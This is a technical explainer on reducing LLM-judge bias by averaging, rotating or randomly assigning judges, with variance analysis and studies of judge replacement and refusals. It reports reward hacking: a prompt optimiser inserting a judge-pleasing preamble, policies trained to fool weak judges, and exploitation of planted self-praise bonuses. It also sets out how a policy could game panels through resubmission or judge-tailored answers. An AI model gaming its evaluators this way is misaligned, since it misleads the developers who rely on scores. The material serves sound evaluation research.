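# Mixing and randomising LLM judges to counter judge-specific bias

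## What judge-specific bias is and how mixing judges is meant to counter it

An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's answer or picks the better of two. Developers use LLM judges when a program can't check the answer, both to rank models on open-ended questions and to provide the score that a model is trained to increase. Every judge has preferences that have little to do with quality, such as for long answers or certain words, and these preferences bias any result that relies on that judge alone. Mixing judges means having several different models grade the answers, together or in turn, so that no single model's preferences determine the outcome.

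In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) used a single LLM judge in a loop where a language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions of an agent that reviews contract clauses. The agent had to flag faulty clauses and explain each decision, and the judge compared each explanation with one written by a human reviewer. The judge gave heavy weight to certain stock terms. Although nothing in the record of earlier edits pointed to this weighting, the rewriting model added an instruction to begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The share of explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding faulty clauses did not change.

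The figures come from single runs, and most of Wahi's test suites held fewer than twenty cases. Every model in the loop also belonged to one developer's family, so the results don't show whether another developer's model would have rewarded the same preamble as a judge. The case for mixing judges depends on this, because adding other models to the grading weakens the trick only if they don't also reward the stock terms.

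### How a language model grades an answer

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic forms of LLM judging. In single-answer grading, the judge receives a question and one answer and returns a number, often from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it receives two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. GPT-4, the strongest judge at the time, agreed with human preferences in over 80% of cases, about as often as people agreed with one another. This result did much to make LLM judging respectable.

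A rubric, a list of weighted criteria, makes the grading more explicit. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the judge returns true or false for each criterion. A program then adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets and divides by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for the right drug, 3 for the dose and 2 for a warning about side effects, and takes off 2 for an invented source. An answer with the drug and the warning scores 7/10, or 0.7; if it also cites an invented source, it scores 0.5. The judge still decides whether the answer meets each criterion, so its preferences can still affect the score, though less than they would without a rubric.

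### The main biases

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of its place in the prompt. When Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) reversed the order of two answers in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the small judge Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict in 32% of cases and the much stronger MiniMax models changed theirs in 12 to 15%. Length bias is a preference for longer answers that say no more than shorter ones. Leniency is a tendency to give generally high or low marks. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) found in *CyclicJudge* that answers from the model Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 8.39 out of 10 with Llama 3.3 70B as judge and 5.99 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Family preference is a tendency to favour answers from models of the judge's own developer or lineage more than their quality justifies. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports it in all four model families it covers. Wahi's case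 shows another bias, a preference for particular wording.

Some of these biases run in opposite directions in different judges, which makes them a natural target for mixing. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) shuffled the order in which a rubric lists its possible scores. GPT-OSS-20B chose the top option too often, while Gemma-3-27B chose the bottom one too often. Reordering alone changed which answer came out best on 15 to 41% of prompts.

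Measuring a judge's leniency once and subtracting it from its scores does not work, because leniency shifts with the task. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient of five judges on general conversation and one of the harshest on mental-health support.

### What averaging removes and what it leaves

A judge's score for an answer is the sum of four parts:

score = true quality + shared bias + judge-specific bias + noise

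Judge-specific bias is an error in one judge's verdicts that the other judges on a panel do not make. Shared bias is an error that all or most of the judges make in the same direction. Noise is the variation in a judge's score when it grades the same answer again. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) models a single judge's score as true reward plus bias plus noise. With several judges, the bias has to be split into shared and judge-specific parts.

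Suppose an answer deserves a 6, but judges A, B and C each add 1 point because it is long. A is lenient and adds 2 more, while B and C are strict and take off 1 each. The scores are 9, 6 and 6, with a mean of 7. Averaging cancels the differences in strictness but leaves the extra point for length, which would remain even with thirty judges if they all had the same length bias. If noise is independent from judge to judge, averaging three scores also reduces its variance to a third of that of a single score.

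Those numbers were chosen to balance. Now suppose that the answer contains a phrase that A rewards with 3 points and that B and C ignore, and that no judge is lenient or strict. The scores are 10, 7 and 7, with a mean of 8, so a third of A's error remains. Averaging cancels judge-specific errors only when they point in opposite directions. If only one judge makes an error, averaging divides it by the number of judges. The median of the same scores is 7, which removes the error entirely, so the aggregation rule (how a panel's verdicts are combined into one) matters. LEXam, a benchmark of Swiss law exams, takes the lowest of its three judges' scores.

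Real scores show the same pattern. With Qwen 2.5 7B as the judge in the conversation test by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen's own answers tied with Gemini's for the top score, at 8.02. Across all five judges, Qwen averaged 7.13 and came last, while Gemini averaged 8.75. Zhu and colleagues call the difference between a judge's average score and the panel's average the judge's offset. The offsets on a panel therefore always sum to zero, so averaging the full panel cancels them. The panel's average can still be wrong, because it includes any bias the judges share and the leftover third of A's quirk.

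Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, go further and warn that simple aggregation rules can amplify errors with a common cause, such as a preference for wordiness or a certain style. For example, if three judges each wrongly prefer a padded answer 70% of the time, independently of one another, the majority will prefer it 78% of the time. Judges also can't be assumed to be independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judges provides about as much information as two independent ones.

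### Three ways to mix judges

In panel averaging, every judge grades every answer and a program combines the scores. Pat Verga and colleagues tried this in 2024 with models from different developers. In rotation, each answer goes to one judge in a fixed cycle, so every judge grades equally often. In random assignment, a program picks one judge from the panel at random for each answer.

The table applies each scheme to ten answers that all deserve a 6. As in the balanced example, all three judges add 1 point for length, A adds another 2, and B and C each take off 1. There is no noise. The last column shows one possible draw.

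| Answer | Panel averaging | Rotation | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C: 7 | A: 9 | B: 6 |
| 2 | A, B, C: 7 | B: 6 | A: 9 |
| 3 | A, B, C: 7 | C: 6 | A: 9 |
| 4 | A, B, C: 7 | A: 9 | C: 6 |
| 5 | A, B, C: 7 | B: 6 | A: 9 |
| 6 | A, B, C: 7 | C: 6 | B: 6 |
| 7 | A, B, C: 7 | A: 9 | A: 9 |
| 8 | A, B, C: 7 | B: 6 | C: 6 |
| 9 | A, B, C: 7 | C: 6 | A: 9 |
| 10 | A, B, C: 7 | A: 9 | B: 6 |
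| Mean | 7.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| Judge calls | 30 | 10 | 10 |

The rotation average differs from the panel's by 0.2 because ten is not a multiple of three, so A grades one extra answer. With nine or twelve answers it would be exactly 7. Random assignment averages 7 only over many draws. If A had been drawn once instead of five times, the mean would have been 6.3. Both methods need a third as many judge calls as panel averaging in this example, but they correct only the average of a set, so individual answers of equal merit still get a 9 or a 6 depending on which judge grades them. Rotation also needs a shuffled set, as Zhu and colleagues point out, because if every third question in a benchmark were about mathematics, one judge would grade all the mathematics.

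### Why repeating or reordering is not enough

Asking one judge several times reduces noise but not the judge's own bias. Yang and colleagues took one, three and five votes from Qwen3-1.7B on a set of deliberately misleading pairs and got accuracies of 0.463, 0.475 and 0.482. A judge that is right less than half the time has little to gain from voting, so the correlation between errors in repeated runs of the same model is better evidence. It was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and about 0.7 for the MiniMax models.

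Swapping the order of two answers counters position bias. Zheng and colleagues call the judge twice, once in each order, and declare a win only if the same answer wins both times. But a judge that favours long answers or its own family's style will favour them in either order. Varying the prompt has a similar limit. *AgentTune* (2026) describes a training toolkit that randomly picks the wording of the judge's prompt on each call, so that a model in training cannot fit one fixed prompt, but the judge is still the same model.

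### Measuring answers and withstanding optimisation

People mix judges for two purposes. The first is fair measurement, where the answers are fixed and the judges have to rank the models that produced them correctly. The second is resistance to optimisation, where the answers change in response to the score.

Best-of-N selection is the simplest kind of optimisation. A model generates N answers and a program keeps the one that the judge scores highest. If all the answers are equally good, the winner is the one whose score has the largest error in its favour. Training on a judge's score goes further because it changes the model itself. The model in training, called the policy, writes several answers to a question, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle then repeats. GRPO, the algorithm behind several of the experiments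 described here, weights each answer by how far its score is above or below its group's average. If one judge scores the whole group, its general leniency therefore cancels out, but the policy can still exploit any bias that depends on features of the answer. Wahi's loop exerted the same pressure through the prompt alone. Reward hacking is a rise in the judge's score without a matching rise in real quality.

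A judge that works acceptably on fixed answers can fail when a model is trained against it. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on school mathematics, with the larger Qwen2.5-3B as a judge that saw each solution but not the correct answer. Before training, at a threshold that accepted 80% of correct solutions, the judge also accepted 36% of wrong ones. Late in training, it accepted 78% of wrong ones. On problems outside the training set, its acceptance rate rose from 0.69 to 0.90, while the model's true accuracy stayed about flat, going from 0.61 to 0.59. The same training raised accuracy by about 0.05 when the reward was based on correct answers, so the lack of improvement was due to the judge. A 7B judge was more reliable, but the share of wrong solutions it accepted still rose from 22% to 54%. It accepted one solution that correctly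 worked out 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave their sum as 31. These models are small by 2026 standards, and each trained model faced only one judge, so the experiment measures the problem but doesn't test whether mixing judges would reduce it.

The gap arises because a bias affects a test on fixed answers only as often as ordinary answers happen to trigger it. If judge A adds 3 points for a phrase that nobody uses, the measurement is unaffected, but an optimiser that finds the phrase can put it in every answer. Wang and colleagues planted biases of this kind. When their judge added a bonus of 0.5 for answers that praised themselves, a Qwen3-4B policy trained on health questions scored 36.1 on the benchmark HealthBench, against 47.4 after training without the bonus and 42.8 before any training. Hacking began between steps 68 and 478 in six of the eight combinations of task and bias. It never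 appeared in the other two, perhaps because the rewarded behaviour was too rare there for the policy to find it.

If only one judge on a panel of three gives such a bonus, averaging the scores reduces it to a third. Whether the behaviour is still worth pursuing depends on how much the other two judges deduct for it, and agreement with human labels on a fixed set is not enough to determine this.

Accuracy on a fixed set of answers can also understate how useful a judge is for training. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B grade each criterion either as true or false or on a scale from 0 to 10. The scale made its verdicts less accurate in all four settings, but policies trained with it did better in seven of eight comparisons, apparently because finer scores produced fewer ties, which give a policy nothing to learn from. They measured accuracy against the majority vote of three stronger models,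 one of which, GPT-OSS-120B, also graded the trained policies, so the study would not have detected a bias common to all three.

Tuning prompts with one judge and scoring the results with another can help show whether a gain depends on the first judge's quirks. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with prompts for law exam questions in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*. For Qwen3-32B, prompts tuned on a strict judge's feedback gained 2.79 points with that judge but only 1.00 with a lenient one. For the larger Qwen3-235B, prompts tuned on the lenient judge's feedback gained 6.74 points with that judge and 12.06 with the strict one. A gain that appears with both judges cannot come only from the first judge's quirks, though it may still come from a bias that both share.

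## What rotation and random assignment cost in the reliability of scores

With a panel of five judges, rotation and random assignment need a fifth of the judge calls that panel averaging needs to score the same answers. Using fewer calls makes scores less reliable, meaning that a repeat of the whole evaluation is more likely to give a different result. Zhu and colleagues, who named their version of rotation CyclicJudge, worked out how much reliability is lost for a model's average score on a benchmark. When every scheme gets the same number of judge calls, rotation is at least as reliable as random assignment and panel averaging. That result applies to averages over many answers, but not to the grade of a single answer or to a panel in which a judge refuses to answer or goes out of service.

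### Where the variance comes from

Zhu and colleagues measure unreliability as variance, the average squared distance between a score and its long-run mean. They split each score into five parts:

score = panel mean + scenario effect + generation effect + judge offset + residual

The panel mean is the average score the full panel would give the model. A scenario is one test item, such as a question, and some scenarios are harder for a model than others. The generation effect is the variation that comes from a model sampling its answers, since a second answer to the same question may be better or worse than the first. The residual covers everything else, including noise in a judge's scores and its reaction to a particular question or answer.

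Suppose a benchmark has n scenarios, the model writes m answers to each, and K judges from a panel of T grade all of them. Let S, G, J and R stand for the variances of the scenario effect, the generation effect, the judge offset and the residual. The variance of the benchmark score is then

S/n + G/(nm) + R/(nmK) + (J/K) × (T − K)/(T − 1)

Adding scenarios shrinks the first three terms but not the judge term, which doesn't contain n because the same K judges grade every scenario. A judge who is lenient on the first scenario is still lenient on the thousandth. Only adding judges reduces this term, and it reaches zero when the whole panel grades, since the full panel's offsets sum to zero.

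On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions with answers graded from 1 to 10, the judge term is much larger than the other terms combined. If one judge from the panel of five grades one Qwen 2.5 7B answer per question, the judge term is 0.947, and the scenario, generation and residual terms add up to 0.041. The square root of the judge term is almost one point on the ten-point scale. Using ten times as many questions would cut the sum of the other terms to 0.004 but would not change the judge term.

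### Three schemes with the same number of judge calls

Suppose each question is limited to B judge calls. If all T judges grade each answer, B calls are enough for only B/T answers. With one judge per answer, they are enough for B answers. The table omits the scenario term S/n because it is the same under every scheme. It uses the MT-Bench estimates for 80 questions and five calls each, so nB = 400.

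| Scheme | Answers per question | Variance | Qwen 2.5 7B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges on each answer | 1 | (T × G + R) / (nB) | 0.0070 | 0.0021 |
| One random judge per answer | 5 | (G + J + R) / (nB) | 0.0067 | 0.0031 |
| Rotation | 5 | (G + R) / (nB) | 0.0044 | 0.0021 |

For Qwen, G is 0.266, J is 0.947 and R is 1.486. With all judges on each answer, the variance is (5 × 0.266 + 1.486) / 400, or 0.0070. Random assignment counts G once instead of five times but adds J, the judge variance, which gives (0.266 + 0.947 + 1.486) / 400, or 0.0067. Rotation also counts G once but leaves out J, because every judge appears equally often and their offsets cancel exactly.

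The first two rows change order between the models because each scheme leaves a different source of error in place. When five judges grade one answer, their offsets cancel, but the score depends on how typical that answer is. Random assignment averages out differences between answers by covering five of them, but the draw of judges adds noise. Grading each answer with the whole panel is better only if J is more than T − 1 (here, four) times G. Qwen's answers to the same question vary a good deal, and its ratio of J to G is 3.6, so random assignment does slightly better. For Claude, the estimate of G is zero, so extra answers don't improve reliability and the full panel does as well as rotation.

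All three schemes are far more reliable than one judge. If a single randomly chosen judge graded all 400 Qwen answers, the variance would be 0.951, about 140 times that of random assignment. Choosing rotation over random assignment makes much less difference. It cuts the variance in the table by 35% for Qwen and 34% for Claude. But if the 80 questions are a sample of what users might ask, the total should include the scenario term, and the reductions shrink to 9% and 13%.

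An evaluator often has only one stored answer per question and can't collect more. The full panel then takes 400 calls and rotation takes 80. By the same formulas, the variance of Qwen's average score is 0.0070 with the full panel, 0.0219 with rotation and 0.0337 with random assignment. For Claude, the variances are 0.0021, 0.0104 and 0.0157. The standard deviation, or typical error, of Qwen's average is 0.08 points with the full panel, 0.15 with rotation and 0.18 with random assignment.

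If more questions are available, the saved calls are best used on them. Zhu and colleagues show that one answer per question on as many questions as possible always gives the lowest variance. With Qwen's figures, 400 calls spread by rotation over 400 questions would give a total variance, including the scenario term, of 0.0082, compared with 0.0235 for 400 calls on 80 questions.

### How often the top model changes

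To test the formulas, Zhu and colleagues used five models as both candidates and judges: Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model wrote ten answers to every MT-Bench question and five to every scenario in MindEval, a benchmark of 50 simulated mental-health support sessions. All five then graded every answer. Zhu and colleagues drew 5,000 random subsamples of these scores for each scheme and budget, and the variances closely matched the formulas' predictions.

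They also ranked the five models in each subsample and counted how often the top model differed from the full panel's top model. With five calls per MT-Bench question, this happened in 51% of subsamples with a single judge, 33% with random assignment, 27% with all judges on each answer and 20% with rotation. At 50 calls per question, the rate fell to 6.7% with random assignment, 2.5% with all judges on each answer and 0.2% with rotation. With a single judge, it stayed at about 50% regardless of the number of calls.

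The 20% for rotation is less serious than it sounds. The full panel gives Gemini 8.75, GPT-5.2 8.72 and Claude 8.61, so a change at the top may only swap two models with nearly equal scores. The single judge's failure is more serious because more data can't fix it. GPT-5.2 ranks itself first when it is the judge, while Llama ranks Claude first.

The judge variance in the formulas also overstates the threat to a ranking. A judge that adds a point to every model's score doesn't change the ranking, as long as it grades all the models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) shows algebraically that when all models share the same questions and judges, general leniency drops out of the differences between their scores, and only a judge's leanings toward particular models remain. General leniency accounts for about three fifths of the judge variance in the average MT-Bench scores that Zhu and colleagues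 report. An evaluator who uses random assignment can remove that part from the comparison by drawing one judge per question and having it grade every model's answer to that question.

The remaining two fifths still limit how reliable one judge's scores can be. Anand collected about 350,000 judgments of 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) and estimated how much of the variation in average scores reflected stable differences between systems. This share is a reliability coefficient, and 0.8 is a conventional minimum. With one current judge grading single answers to MT-Bench questions, the coefficient could not exceed 0.798 even with unlimited questions. With 30 questions, it took five such judges to reach 0.8. On another question set, Arena-Hard, one current judge was enough.

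Pairwise comparison needed even less mixing. When Anand's judges picked the better of two answers, with both orders tested, the limit for a single judge rose to 0.986. That experiment covered only 11 systems and four judges, but even the low end of its uncertainty range, 0.934, was above the 0.798 for single-answer grading. Much of the instability that rotation reduces therefore comes from asking judges for a number. A pairwise judge can still be biased even when its results are reliable.

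MindEval gives a weaker case for rotation. Four of its five judges ranked the models identically, and a single judge picked a different top model in 20% of subsamples. With five calls per scenario, all three mixed schemes agreed with the panel's top model every time, so the ranking is no basis for choosing among them. The leading model was ahead by half a point on a five-point scale, which made it easy for any scheme to identify. Rankings were similarly stable in *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of magistrate-level legal writing, where leaving out any one of the four judges moved no model by more than two places.

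### What the comparison assumes

Zhu and colleagues use the five judges' mean score as the reference, so a scheme does well in their tests if it reproduces that mean, including any bias the judges share.

Such a bias can go unnoticed even when ratings are reliable and correlate strongly with human scores. In the tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) simulated ratings of 120 short written requests by three judge models and built in a reward for length that the simulated human raters did not share. The averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.93 and correlated at 0.88 with the human scores. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human scores with the length of each request.

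The reference also assumes a fixed panel. The judge term vanishes at K = T because the question is what these five judges think. If they stand in for all competent judges, they are a sample, and some judge variance remains even when all five grade. In Kishore's example, reliability is 0.98 for a claim about three particular judges and 0.93 for a claim about judges in general. Rotation doesn't protect against a badly chosen panel, and crossed experiments, discussed later, show how much a different panel can change the results.

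Rotation balances only a judge's average leniency, not how that leniency varies by type of question. For example, a judge may be lenient on reasoning and strict on creative writing. This variation adds to the residual noise, which averaging over more calls reduces.

The budget also counts judge calls as if they all cost the same, but prices vary widely. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which AI agents repair broken production software, lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, two and a half times the price of Claude Opus 5.5. When prices differ this much, giving every judge an equal share of the calls is no longer the cheapest way to reach a given reliability. Zhu and colleagues leave open how to divide the calls in that case.

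The budget also leaves out the cost of producing the answers. For the same number of judge calls, rotation grades five new answers where the full panel grades one, and its advantage depends on having those extra answers. Chat replies are cheap to produce. In Incident-Arena, however, one attempt at a repair cost between $0.81 and $6.27 on average, depending on the model, so paying for five attempts to save on judging could easily cost more than it saves.

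### The grade of a single answer

A benchmark average hides how much each answer's grade depends on which judge graded it. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve judges graded 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B graded 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 189 points below them, so an essay graded by Claude instead of Llama would have scored 219 points lower on average. Checking each judge's correlation with human scores, as is usual, would not have revealed this difference, because all twelve had similar correlations, from 0.47 to 0.56.

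Sunkavalli's variance estimates imply that a grade from one randomly drawn judge typically lies about 98 points from the average of all twelve. If every judge's average offset were known and subtracted, the error would still be about 75 points, because judges also disagree about particular essays and give different scores when rerun. Averaging all twelve judges would reduce the error to about 13 points.

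The same figures show that mixing can make comparisons between individual answers worse. When one judge grades two essays on the same topic, its general severity affects both scores and cancels out of the difference, which doesn't happen when two different judges grade them. The typical error in the difference, again measured against the panel's average, is about 103 points with one judge and 139 with two. Rotation is therefore a poor way to rank individual answers, though it is a good way to rank models. If a program chooses the best of several answers that were each graded by a different judge, it will tend to choose the one graded by the most lenient judge. Sending all the candidates to the same judge avoids this, though that judge's tastes then decide the choice.

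Calibrating judges on the task at hand helps, but not enough for decisions about individuals. When Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human scores to correct each judge's average severity, the typical error against the human scores fell from 191 to 160 points. Before calibration, with a pass mark of 600, the harsh judge Nova Lite failed 56% of all essays despite their passing human scores. Calibration cut this to 10%, but now 16% of all essays passed despite failing human scores. The human scores came from online correction services and contain errors too, which may explain some of the remaining disagreement.

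Pairwise verdicts are also unstable. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' stored answers to 500 difficult prompts, each in both orders. An identical rerun moved the overall score by only about one point out of 100 but changed the outcome (a win for one model, a win for the other or a tie) on 21.2% of the prompts. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the overall score by only 0.18 points but changed 38.3% of the outcomes. Rerunning GPT-4.1 alone would account for about half of those changes. The rest came from switching judges, which includes differences in how the two providers run their models. This split is approximate because Yorke ran the Gemini comparison only once.

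These changes were concentrated in close cases. A rerun changed the outcome 43.4% of the time when GPT-4.1 had called a tie, but about 5% of the time when it had shown one of its strongest preferences. An evaluator who needs dependable individual verdicts could start with one judge per item and add the rest of the panel where the first verdict is close, though this would miss cases where the first judge is confident but wrong.

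The noise in a verdict also depends on which judge is drawn. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13 to 0.24% of its verdicts on a rerun and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5 to 10%. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges each changed about 14% of their verdicts on average, and one of them, GPT-4.1-mini, changed 56% on a single reasoning task. A stable judge isn't necessarily accurate, so stability alone isn't enough reason to fill a panel with the steadiest judges.

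Software between the evaluator and the judge can hide the noise in scores. Anand found that a gateway was storing replies and returning the stored reply when the program repeated a request. The replies were identical in 99.8% of cases, which would have made every judge look perfectly consistent.

### Refusals and missing verdicts

Rotation cancels offsets only if every judge returns its share of verdicts. In Incident-Arena, Fu and colleagues asked four judges to read the records of 3,000 repair attempts and flag signs of reward hacking. Only 2,272 attempts received scores from all four. Fu and colleagues attribute the gap to refusals by the model providers, and nearly all of it comes from one judge, Claude Opus 5.5, which refused to score 696 attempts.

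The judges also differed greatly in how readily they flagged an attempt. The table gives each judge's refusals, its flag rate on the 2,272 shared attempts, and the number of verdicts it would return if a rotation sent it 750 of the 3,000 attempts and its refusal rate stayed the same.

| Judge | Refused, of 3,000 | Flagged | Verdicts from 750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 138 | 15.0% | 716 |
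| Claude Opus 5.5 | 696 | 20.2% | 576 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 28.4% | 750 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 68.3% | 747 |

A balanced rotation would flag 33.0% of attempts, the mean of the four rates. If the program drops refused attempts, the two Claude judges count for less and the figure rises to 34.0%. If it sends GPT-6 Astra every attempt that Opus 5.5 refuses, the figure rises to about 36%. The fallback rule can therefore move the result by about three points even if the agents don't change. Averaging each judge's verdicts first and then taking the mean of the four averages corrects this, provided that the refused attempts resemble the others.

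Missing scores often don't fall at random, and their pattern does more harm than their number. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) tested five judges on answers from a dental hygiene coach and found that missing scores clustered in particular judges and criteria and, for one judge, in longer prompts. Rerunning the local judges on the missing items produced the same failures. The analysis then used only answers that every judge had scored, so its results describe the answers that were easy for all five to process. In Kishore's simulated data, by contrast, deleting 3% of the ratings at random changed almost nothing.

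Refusals tend to occur on sensitive material, where missing scores matter most. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes a Claude judge that refused to score two of six safety questions regardless of the answer. The program averaged the category over the other four, and the original results did not show that two questions were missing. On a panel, another judge could have scored them, but in a rotation they would have received a score only if they happened to be assigned to a judge that would grade them.

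A judge can also fail to return a score even when it doesn't refuse. Some of the reasoning models in Anand's study used up their token allowance before giving a score and returned empty text. One of them failed so often on longer prompts that Anand removed it from that part of the study, along with 12 of the 50 questions. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) record refusals separately from unreadable replies in *JudgeSense*, a benchmark of how judges respond to reworded instructions. This helps in a rotation because a larger token allowance or a better parser may fix an unreadable reply, while a refusal requires another judge.

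### Replacing a judge

An evaluation that runs for months will probably lose some of its judges before it ends. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 after it had graded the Portuguese essays but before it could grade the English ones. Each judge's offset is measured from the panel mean, which changes when the panel's membership changes. Scores from before and after the change are therefore not on the same scale, even if the rotation is perfectly balanced in both periods.

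In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the Portuguese essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5. A school that had switched from 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would have seen a large drop in scores even if its students wrote just as well. If the model were one of five judges on a panel, the same switch would lower every essay's average score by about 27 points. With rotation among the five judges, it would lower every fifth essay's score by 133 points and leave the others unchanged.

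Anchors, a fixed set of answers that every judge regrades from time to time, can reveal such a shift. *Who Drifted* (2026) explains that because the anchors never change, a change in their scores can come only from the judge, whereas a change in the scores of new answers may come from the model under test. In a rotation, each judge has to grade the anchors separately. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays graded by both versions were enough to detect four of five version changes with a probability of at least 86%. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays. Correcting each version with 100 human-scored essays removed, on average, almost all of the false 133-point decline, although any single correction was typically off by 6.6 points.

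A correction of this kind works only if the new judge ranks the answers roughly as the old one did. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three judges score the same research proposals. Switching versions replaced between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, depending on the judge. This was 12 to 35 percentage points more than rerunning the same version replaced. The new Gemma judge gave lower scores to weak proposals and higher scores to strong ones than the old version did, so no single correction could have fitted both. Developers also can't assume that a newer version is a better judge, since Yang and colleagues found no robust gain in accuracy between successive releases of the MiniMax models.

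The new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, so a developer who read a few of them might not have noticed the problem. When a panel's scores are averaged, such a judge adds nearly the same amount to every answer's score, and the other judges still determine the order. In a rotation of five judges, a fifth of the answers would get only this judge's score, which carries almost no information.

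Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls on anchors before a new judge takes over. If more than half of the new judge's scores fall on one value, the developer should not use it. If it reorders the anchors more than rerunning either judge does, the developer should keep the old judge or grade the old answers again with the new one. Correcting the average is enough only when neither problem appears. Zhang and Yang set the test's thresholds by convention and formalised them only after they had data from these replacements. They later applied the same thresholds to two more pairs of models, and both pairs needed a correction under the test's rules. When they rescored a larger set of proposals with one of the pairs, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the correction reduced disagreement about which proposals cleared the score threshold from 33% to 19%.

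## Mathematical analysis of panels under optimisation

Random assignment makes a benchmark average noisier than grading by the full panel, but the two averages agree over many draws. Likewise, a policy trained to maximise its expected score gains as much from one randomly drawn judge as from the panel's mean score, so drawing judges at random doesn't in itself make a panel harder to game. The two schemes differ only when something other than plain averaging turns scores into rewards, such as applying a pass mark, picking the best candidate or rescaling rewards.

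### Why a random draw and the mean set the same target

Let s_j(y) be the score that judge j gives to answer y. If a program draws one of J judges with equal probability, the expected score of y is

[s_1(y) + s_2(y) + … + s_J(y)] / J

This is also the panel's mean score. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward under both schemes, so the same policy is best under both. Many training methods also penalise the policy for drifting from the original model, but that penalty doesn't depend on the judges.

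Drawing one judge at random also gives the same average training update as using the panel's mean score. In the simplest policy-gradient training, each update multiplies an answer's score by the direction that makes the answer more likely. This direction doesn't depend on which judge is drawn, so averaging over the draw only replaces the score with the panel's mean. Rotating through the judges has the same effect over a full cycle if their order is unrelated to the questions.

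Suppose a stock phrase raises judge A's score by 4 points and lowers each of the other four judges' scores by 1.5 points. The mean changes by (4 − 6)/5 = −0.4 points, so both schemes discourage the phrase. If the other four judges ignored it, the phrase would add 0.8 points under both schemes, and a policy would adopt it if it had no other downside.

A short training run can, by chance, reward behaviour that the panel penalises on average. Over ten random draws, the phrase raises the total score if A grades at least three of the answers, which happens 32% of the time. Over 100 draws, A has to grade at least 28, which happens about 3% of the time.

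Noise also harms training even when it leaves the target unchanged. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, model a pass/fail reward that is sometimes wrong at random. Suppose that half of a policy's answers are correct and that the judge misgrades 20% of the correct answers and 20% of the incorrect ones. By their formula, the learning signal is then 60% as strong as it would be without noise. They prove that training with such noise settles at a lower success rate than training with clean rewards, though still above the starting point. If five judges made such errors independently, their majority would be wrong only 5.8% of the time and would preserve 88% of the signal, but this would take five times as many judge calls.

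### Pass marks and repeated attempts

Drawing one judge at random gives the same expected verdict as averaging all the judges' pass/fail verdicts, but not the same result as a majority vote. An answer that wrongly satisfies one judge in five has a mean verdict of 0.2, so a randomly drawn judge passes it 20% of the time, while a majority vote always rejects it. If the same answer gets up to ten attempts, each with an independently drawn judge, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%.

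| Judges wrongly satisfied, of five | Majority | One random draw | At least one pass in ten draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never passes | 20% | 89% |
| 2 | Never passes | 40% | 99.4% |
| 3 | Always passes | 60% | 99.99% |
| 5 | Always passes | 100% | 100% |

Assigning one judge to each question and keeping it for every attempt stops a system from getting an answer accepted just by resubmitting it. It doesn't stop the system from submitting five different answers, each tailored to a different judge. On a single attempt, however, a randomly drawn judge does better than a majority vote against an error that three of the five judges share, because the draw may pick one of the two judges that reject the answer.

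Random draws can also deter gaming if gaming is expensive. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) studies applicants who can alter their details, at a cost, to pass an automated test such as a credit check. The applicants know which classifiers might assess them but not which one will, and they maximise their chance of acceptance minus the cost of the alterations.

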